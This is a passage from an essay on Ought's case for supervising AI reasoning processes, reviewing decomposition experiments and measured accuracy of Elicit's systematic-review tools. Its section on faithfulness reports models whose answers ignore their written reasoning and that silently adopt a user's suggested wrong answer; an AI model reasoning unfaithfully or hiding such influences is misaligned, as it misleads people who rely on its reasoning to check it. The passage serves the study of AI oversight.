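Ought got the order about right, but its dates were too early. It had also imagined a user training a model to watch for new papers on a question. Elicit released alerts for new papers in June 2025, and its Routines can now update a whole analysis on a schedule.

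The last goal remains far off. Elicit's *Planning is unsolved*, from May 2026, asks why models that are getting better at long tasks still help so little with planning a clinical program or a product launch. Stuhlmüller wrote that they also helped little when he planned Elicit's own work. He told The Cognitive Revolution that models were "surprisingly useless" for company strategy, even with access to his email and the company's messages. Ought had most wanted a process-based assistant for this kind of task.

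### Whether to check the process or the answer

In 2022, Ought argued that people should supervise process. By June 2026, Stuhlmüller thought it was "still open" how far the solution should be better checks on output or on process. Elicit's *How AI will change Pharma R&D*, from April 2026, still defines correctness as having followed the kind of process that people would expect, in advance, to find the right answer. Its example is choosing a biological target for a new drug, where a wrong choice can look right for three to five years, until a clinical trial fails and several hundred million dollars have been lost.

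Byun said the team learned from ICE that going through a model's steps in order is often a poor way to find errors. Doing so repeats much of the work of producing the answer, so it doesn't scale. At one minute per task, checking the 142 tasks in the example would take over two hours, and checking a review of 10,000 papers with two tasks each would take about 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks.

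This is a serious problem for the original proposal, because an expert who can understand every small step may not have time to read them all. Byun suggested independent checks instead, such as testing whether the claims are logically consistent and how much the conclusion changes when an assumption changes. These checks are much faster, but a wrong answer can pass them.

A written program is another partial solution. The four lines in the example describe all 142 tasks, so a person can examine the overall procedure in minutes and then check a sample of the judgments. Elicit's design may therefore be better for supervision than ICE's complete tree of steps, though both contain the same kind of information.

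### Certificates of reasoning

Stuhlmüller would like each answer to carry a certificate of reasoning, which might list what the system examined, link claims to sources, and explain how the conclusion would change with different input. He suggested that such certificates are underdeveloped outside mathematics probably because they are too much work for people to write and because people don't see their own thinking clearly.

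The log of an Elicit program could supply part of a certificate. Suppose a search for papers that refute a claim returns 1,000 papers, and the screening model rejects 900. A reader can draw 60 of the rejected papers at random and check them. If 5% of the 900 were wrongly rejected, the chance of finding no mistakes in the sample would be at most

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

So an error-free sample is good evidence that the model wrongly rejected fewer than 5% of the papers. The reader gets this evidence by checking 60 papers instead of 900, and doesn't have to trust the model's account of its own work.

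But 5% of 900 is 45 papers, and one could be enough to refute the claim. The sample also leaves out papers that the search never found. Showing that no refuting paper exists is Stuhlmüller's best example of a task that needs a certificate, but it is therefore also one of the hardest to certify. The certificate is much stronger for an estimate that combines many studies, where a few missing papers may not matter.

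### Explicit world models

Stuhlmüller also hopes to have models write down their understanding of a subject in a form people can inspect. He calls this a world model, though he isn't sure that's the best name. The idea became concrete when a friend had cancer and he used Elicit to search for treatments. After he filtered the results for relevance, about 5,000 papers remained. He doubted that a model could reason coherently about all of them at once, even if they fitted into its input.

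Andrej Karpathy has suggested one solution, which is for the model to build a kind of wiki by writing notes in a folder of text files, then revising and reorganizing them as it reads. This is flexible, but Stuhlmüller also wants to ask what will happen to a patient, what would happen under a different treatment, and what would have happened if doctors had chosen differently. Researchers have long used causal models for such questions. These models state explicitly what affects what, so a person can change one thing and work out the consequences.

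The right form depends on the subject. For a cancer treatment, a diagram might show an antibody binding to its target and the cell then releasing a substance. For Elicit's own plans, Stuhlmüller would prefer a spreadsheet of features, users and revenue over time, perhaps with a chart of which features depend on which. The difficult part is keeping the spreadsheet and chart consistent, so that the model doesn't make conflicting predictions from them.

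An explicit model might also make AI's estimates more stable. Stuhlmüller said that a language model may put the chance of a clinical trial failing at 30%, then change its mind when someone mentions the average failure rate. An expert would usually have considered that already. Suppose the AI has written down a 40% chance that the dose is too low, a 60% chance of failure if it is, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The overall chance of failure has to be

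0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36

so an answer of 30% contradicts the AI's own assumptions. If new evidence raises the first figure to 50%, the chance of failure rises to 40%, and anyone can see why. A leading question that adds no evidence should change nothing.

The calculation is only as good as the three estimates, which come from an opaque model. People can rely on the written model only if the system uses it to answer questions. A language model could keep excellent notes and still answer from patterns in its weights. Elicit's DSL suggests a way to prevent this, by having ordinary software calculate the answer from the written model.

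World models revive a less prominent part of Ought's 2022 argument, the aim of limiting stored information that people can't read. If an AI records what it learns about a disease in a shared document instead of in its weights, people and other AI systems can correct it. Stuhlmüller described this as a form of continual learning that people can inspect, which is close to what the company had called for in *Against RL*. He called it an ongoing research project rather than a problem Elicit had solved.

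## What measurements show about decomposition and about Elicit

To test whether decomposition helps, a researcher could give a model the same task twice, once in small separate steps and once as a whole. Both versions should get the same sources and about the same amount of computation, because a model called 100 times has more chances to be right than one called once. The researcher would then compare how often each version is right and how easily a person who doesn't know the answer can find its mistakes. Ought's case depends on both measures. A slightly less accurate system could still be worth having if people can catch its errors, but greater accuracy without easier checking would not help people supervise the system.

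The experiments that Ought, Elicit and Anthropic published between 2020 and 2023 each meet some of these conditions.

### Judges who saw only one step

Ought's early measurements came from experiments with people. In the experiment that Ought (2020) reported in January of that year, an expert read one of Roger Ebert's movie reviews and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then argued for the claim with subclaims and short quotations from the review, and a second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold. At least four judges rated every step, and Ought accepted a claim only if all its steps passed.

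The analysis covers 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. When they also saw quotations for and against the claim, the method classified 65% of claims correctly. With subclaims linking the quotations to the claim, it classified 69% correctly. Ought noted that its results don't show whether this difference is real. It had also chosen the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, separately for each kind of argument. Under another plausible rule, accuracy with subclaims was only 55%.

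The experiment had no judge who read the whole argument at once, so it can't show what splitting the argument gained or lost. Its failures are more informative. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. Quotations from the review called the characters "rich kids" and "brats", which seemed to support the claim. The reviewer meant immature adults, but the evidence for this was too scattered for any short quotation to convey. Under one rule, Ought wrongly accepted nine claims, and in eight of these cases judges had overlooked that key evidence was missing, which is hard to notice for someone who sees only one step.

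*Solving Math Problems by Relay* describes a related effort in which people took turns working on a problem. One person involved later wrote that there wasn't "much to conclude" on the larger scientific question.

### Whether splitting a task makes answers more accurate

In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues tested decomposition with language models on three tasks related to Elicit. The first was to find out whether a clinical trial used a placebo and, if so, what it was. The second was to list a paper's experiments, the groups in each trial, and how well participants stuck to the treatment. The third was to answer questions from QASPER, a public dataset of questions about natural language processing papers.

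The baseline was the method Elicit used at the time, in which one model picked the most relevant paragraph and a version of GPT-3 answered from it. The team used ICE's records to find the step that had failed, improved it and tried again, then tested the result on papers it had set aside.

| Question | Answers scored | Elicit's baseline | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
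| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| What experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| What groups did each trial have? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| Did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| QASPER questions | 100 | 38% | 69% |

These are large gains, and the QASPER result is especially useful because the team had developed the method on the clinical trials. But the baseline already had two steps, so the table mostly compares a good decomposition with a poor one. The team came closest to testing no decomposition on the placebo task, when it put the paper into a single prompt. This scored 69% on whether there was a placebo and 30% on what it was. The final version did much better, but it also used many more model calls.

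A simple program that looked for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" scored 94% on the first question, answering correctly for only two fewer trials than the final version. It scored only 10% on describing the placebo.

Most of the gains did not come from imitating how an expert reasons. The team had written steps that identified each group in a trial and asked whether any received a placebo, but nearly all the improvement came from asking the same question about every paragraph. For the question about sticking to the treatment, a better way of choosing paragraphs raised accuracy from 53% to 61%, and adding worked examples raised it to 70%. Adding a step to the better selection, either to discard unneeded paragraphs or to fill in missing context, lowered accuracy to 54%. Reppert and colleagues wrote that their decompositions helped mostly by letting the model use long texts more effectively.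 A model that can read a whole paper accurately needs this help less.

A second comparison suggests that stronger models gain less. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, checked summaries for hallucinations by splitting each one into claims and asking a model about each claim separately. If the model gives claim *i* a probability *p*ᵢ of being supported, the whole summary gets

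*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ

and the method flags the summary if *P* is too low.

A test of the method used 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark with pairs of summaries in which one contains a subtle hallucination. ChatGPT was right 71.2% of the time when it checked claims separately, and 63.3% when it listed and checked them all in one prompt. This comparison is close to fair because the model and task were the same, and the main difference was whether the claims were checked in separate calls. With GPT-4, checking claims separately scored 76.2%, against 75.5% for ordinary step-by-step reasoning in one prompt, a gap small enough that it could easily be chance.

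Anthropic's study comes closest to the ideal design. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, gave one Claude model 1,200 multiple-choice questions and varied only how it worked on them. Asked whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore, for example, the model could:

- answer directly, after seeing worked examples;
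- reason in a chain of thought;
- write subquestions, such as when each band formed, and answer them in the same text;
- write the same kind of subquestions but answer each in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.

The last method is the closest to factored cognition.

| | Direct answer | Chain of thought | Subquestions, same text | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
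| Correct answers | 79.7% | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answer changed after a planted mistake | – | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 16.6 points | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

Writing subquestions barely reduced accuracy, but answering them in isolation reduced it by about four points compared with a chain of thought. This was partly because the model sometimes wrote subquestions that nobody could answer without more context. Reppert and colleagues also cite earlier work by Press and others, in which models got about 40% of questions wrong even when they had answered every subquestion correctly.

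Decomposition helped most when the model was weak or the text was long. When the model already had all the information it needed, splitting the work helped little or did slight harm. These models all date from 2022 and 2023, before reasoning models, so it is uncertain how much today's models would gain or lose.

### Whether it makes errors easier to find

The lower rows of the table are more favorable to Ought. They measure whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. The researchers planted a mistake in the reasoning, let the model continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. With a chain of thought it rarely did, which suggests that the model's answer often did not depend on what it wrote. When the model answered subquestions in separate contexts, the final answer changed more than three times as often.

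In another test, the user suggested a wrong answer. The model often gave that answer and never mentioned the suggestion in its reasoning. Answering subquestions in separate contexts reduced this effect, because a model given only the question of when The Shins formed has no information about which answer the user prefers. Writing the subquestions in the same text gave no such protection and did worse than a chain of thought, so the benefit depends on the isolation that Ought had built into ICE.

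Faithful reasoning has a drawback, because a system that relies on its steps also relies on any mistakes in them. If a planted error changes the answer a third of the time, an accidental one may do so as often. This drawback is acceptable only if somebody finds the error, and Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't measure whether people could.

Reppert and colleagues found errors by inspecting steps. They traced two sets of the baseline's errors to the step that chose the paragraph: all 14 mistakes about whether there was a placebo, and all 51 cases in which it missed information about adherence to the treatment. A single prompt doesn't produce a record of steps to inspect. But the team always had the correct answers and knew which cases to inspect, unlike someone using Elicit on a new question.

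George and Stuhlmüller came closer to that situation, and their results are mixed. When they hired non-experts to judge claims about academic papers, the raters agreed only 38% of the time on which claims were unsupported. This is a problem for Ought's argument, which assumes that people can judge small steps reliably. The errors in the summaries were often subtle. One summary stated that certain family doctors had secured shorter waiting times for their patients, but the abstract said only that the study had investigated whether they had.

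A model's critique helped with such cases. The two inspected about a hundred claims by hand and agreed with GPT-4 on all the claims it labeled supported and 66% of those it labeled unsupported. They thought they would probably have missed many of the errors without its critiques. A person could therefore save time by checking only the claims labeled unsupported, as long as the model continues to miss so few errors.

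George and Stuhlmüller also used the critiques to correct summaries of eight abstracts each, with questions taken from Elicit searches. The estimated number of hallucinations per summary fell from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4, and from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2. Asking GPT-4 to find and fix its own errors without separate checks made the summaries worse. But they counted hallucinations with the same kind of automatic check that had guided the corrections, which tends to favor the corrected summaries, so the real improvement may be smaller.

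### Elicit's accuracy on systematic reviews

Elicit's more recent figures are for a finished product. In May 2026, Elicit reported 95% search recall, 97% for abstract screening, 99% for full-text screening and 96% for data extraction "across 994 Cochrane reviews". Cochrane is an organization known for careful systematic reviews of health research.

*Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, a November 2026 conference abstract by Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues, gives the details. Four of the eight authors work for Elicit and the other four for the drug company Pfizer. None of the rates is based on all 994 reviews.

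| Stage | What the rate measures | Result | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Share of a review's included studies that the search found | 95.0% | 7,532 studies, 888 reviews |
| Abstract screening | Share of relevant papers kept | 96.9% | 931 relevant papers, 108 reviews |
| Full-text screening | Share of relevant papers kept | 99.5% | 377 papers in all, 74 reviews |
| Extraction | Share of extraction tasks done correctly | 95.6% | 319 tasks, 28 reviews |

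The search figure is an average over reviews. Most scored 100%, so the rest must have averaged below 90%. A researcher can't tell in advance whether their own review will be one of the lower-scoring ones. The team used each published review's title as the search query, and a title written after the review was finished may describe its subject better than a researcher's first question would.

A system that keeps every paper will keep all the relevant ones, so a test of screening must also measure the share of irrelevant papers rejected. Elicit rejected 92.5% of the irrelevant abstracts but only 70.1% of the irrelevant full papers. By Elicit's own figures, two human reviewers screening abstracts keep 98% of the relevant papers, slightly more than Elicit, but reject only 69% of the irrelevant ones.

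In the test, 70% of the abstracts that Elicit kept were relevant. That share would be much lower in a typical review, because about 15% of the test abstracts were relevant and a typical search returns a smaller proportion. Suppose a search returns 5,000 abstracts, 50 of them relevant. If Elicit kept relevant and irrelevant abstracts at the same rates as in the test, it would keep about 48 of the 50, along with about 370 irrelevant ones. Only about one in nine of the abstracts it kept would be relevant, but reviewers would still have more than 4,500 fewer abstracts to read.

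The extraction test covered a study's methods, participants and interventions. It left out the results, which matter most in a review and are often the hardest part to extract.

### How errors add up across the steps

A fact reaches the final table correctly only if Elicit finds the study, keeps it twice and extracts the fact correctly. If the four rates multiply, the chance of this is

0.950 × 0.969 × 0.995 × 0.956 ≈ 0.876

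or about 88%. For a review that should include 50 studies, Elicit would lose about four before extraction. If it then filled in ten columns for the remaining 46, about 20 of the 460 entries would be wrong.

Multiplying the stages' rates assumes that errors are independent, so that a study that is hard to find is no more likely than others to fail screening. In practice the same unusual studies may cause trouble at every stage, in which case the errors would overlap and more studies would get through without any. The overall rate still couldn't exceed 95%, the rate of the weakest stage. If the errors never overlapped, the failure rates would add up to 13% and the overall rate would be 87%, which is only slightly below the product because the error rates are so low.

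A more doubtful assumption is that the rates apply to the same studies. Tang and colleagues measured them on different sets of reviews, and averaged the search rate over reviews but pooled the others over papers or tasks. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors. Elicit links each extracted value to its source, so a person can fix a wrong dose, but a study that never appeared has no link to check.

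### What independent researchers found

In *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, Lau and Golder (2025) tested the Review mode of Elicit Pro in February and March 2025. They turned the questions from four finished reviews into Elicit queries and adjusted the screening criteria to match those of the original reviews. Elicit then screened the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant.

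On average, Elicit found 39.5% of the studies that belonged in each review, whereas the original searches had found 94.5%. But 41.8% of the papers it included were eligible, compared with 7.6% of those the original reviewers had to screen. It also found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had missed, so published reviews are not a perfect standard.

The study's counts make it possible to separate searching from screening.

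| Original review | Studies included | Found by Elicit's search | Also kept by Elicit's screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 56 | 25 | 14 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity programs | 50 | 23 | 12 |
| Drugs in fertility treatment | 48 | 36 | 32 |
| Breast reconstruction | 41 | 20 | 12 |
| Total | 195 | 104 | 70 |

The search found 53% of the studies, and screening kept 67% of those. Most of the studies the search missed were in Semantic Scholar, the database Lau and Golder say Elicit was searching, so the main problem was how the search chose the 500 papers. Screening also let through nine papers published before 2015, despite an explicit rule against them that ordinary software would have applied correctly.

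These results are far below Elicit's 2026 figures, partly because the product has changed. The 2026 version can gather up to 40,000 papers and add keyword searches of medical databases. The four reviews may also have been unusually hard, since one looked for other reviews and another for economic analyses. But the tested version was from about the same time as Elicit's own earlier evaluation, which found that screening correctly kept 94% of papers. The gap between 94% and 67% is a good reason to wait for independent tests of the newer version before relying on its figures.

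*Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers* (Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues, 2025) tested extraction by comparing Elicit's answers on 20 randomized trials with summaries that trained reviewers had written for a nursing database. It used the version of Elicit available in August and September 2024. Of 140 answers, 4.3% were different or wrong, and 45.7% were partly right but left out something important. The remaining half matched the human summary or correctly added to it.

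Elicit did best on study design, where it gave more detail than the reviewers in every trial. It did worst on the effects of the treatment, where 19 of 20 answers were incomplete. Tang and colleagues left this kind of information out of their extraction test.

The 4.3% error rate and the 4.4% implied by Elicit's 2026 accuracy may measure different things. The results could be equally good if Tang and colleagues accepted incomplete answers, but if they required complete ones, Elicit has improved greatly. Bianchi and colleagues also warned that human reviewers choose different details, so an answer one reviewer considers incomplete may suit another. They recommended that people check Elicit's extractions.

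### Benchmarks for search and decisions

In July 2026 Elicit also reported outperforming five other search systems on BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, by retrieving more of the papers that experts rely on. It added a comparison with web search engines in August. These tests cover only search, the first step of a review, so a system with a better search engine can score higher whether or not the rest of it works in small steps.

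BioDecisionBench, Elicit's drug-development test, is closer to the hard-to-verify tasks Ought cared about. Elicit reported that its agent raised 76.7% of the important considerations, while Claude Opus 5 Max raised 68.8%. The agent differs from a general model in its structure, but it also has its own data sources and guidance on how to reason, so structure may not explain the whole lead. Elicit's change log also mentions training on this test. If that training included the agent, part of the lead may come from practice.

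The score also rewards raising considerations, not weighing them well, so it may favor longer answers, much as the medical rubrics did.

### Why none of this isolates process supervision

None of Elicit's figures include a comparison with a version of Elicit that lacks the separate steps. Its screening might reach 97% because each paper gets its own model call, or because 2026 models read well. Comparing results from different years doesn't show which explanation is right, because the company changed its models, search engine and interface between tests.

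Even a clean comparison of that kind would test only decomposition, while Ought's proposal also covered how to train the parts. Elicit now uses models trained on outcomes, so good results from its steps are partly due to outcome-based training. The 2023 experiments don't test that part of the proposal either. Radhakrishnan and colleagues changed how a model answered questions but not how it was trained, and Reppert and colleagues had the correct answers when they supervised steps.

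A proper test would train two copies of one model, giving one copy feedback on each step of a literature review and the other the same amount of feedback on finished reviews. Both would then answer questions whose answers experts know but the supervisors don't. The researchers would count the errors and how many of them the supervisors caught in an hour. Uesato and colleagues made the first half of this comparison for math problems, where right answers are easy to recognize.

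The randomized trial of Elicit that Ought suggested in 2022 was less ambitious. It is unclear whether anyone ran it, and no such trial appears in Elicit's list of blog posts up to November 2026. The closest is a trial that the company cited in May 2026, which tested whether Elicit was no worse than experienced reviewers at extracting data. Over 5,100 data points, Elicit's hallucination rate of 1.0% matched the reviewers' rate. This result is useful but covers only one step, and Ought had wanted to know whether people reason better with the tool.

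Ought's trial would not have isolated the effect of process supervision either, because the people without Elicit would have had no comparable AI. The trial would have needed a third group with an equally capable assistant that works end to end.
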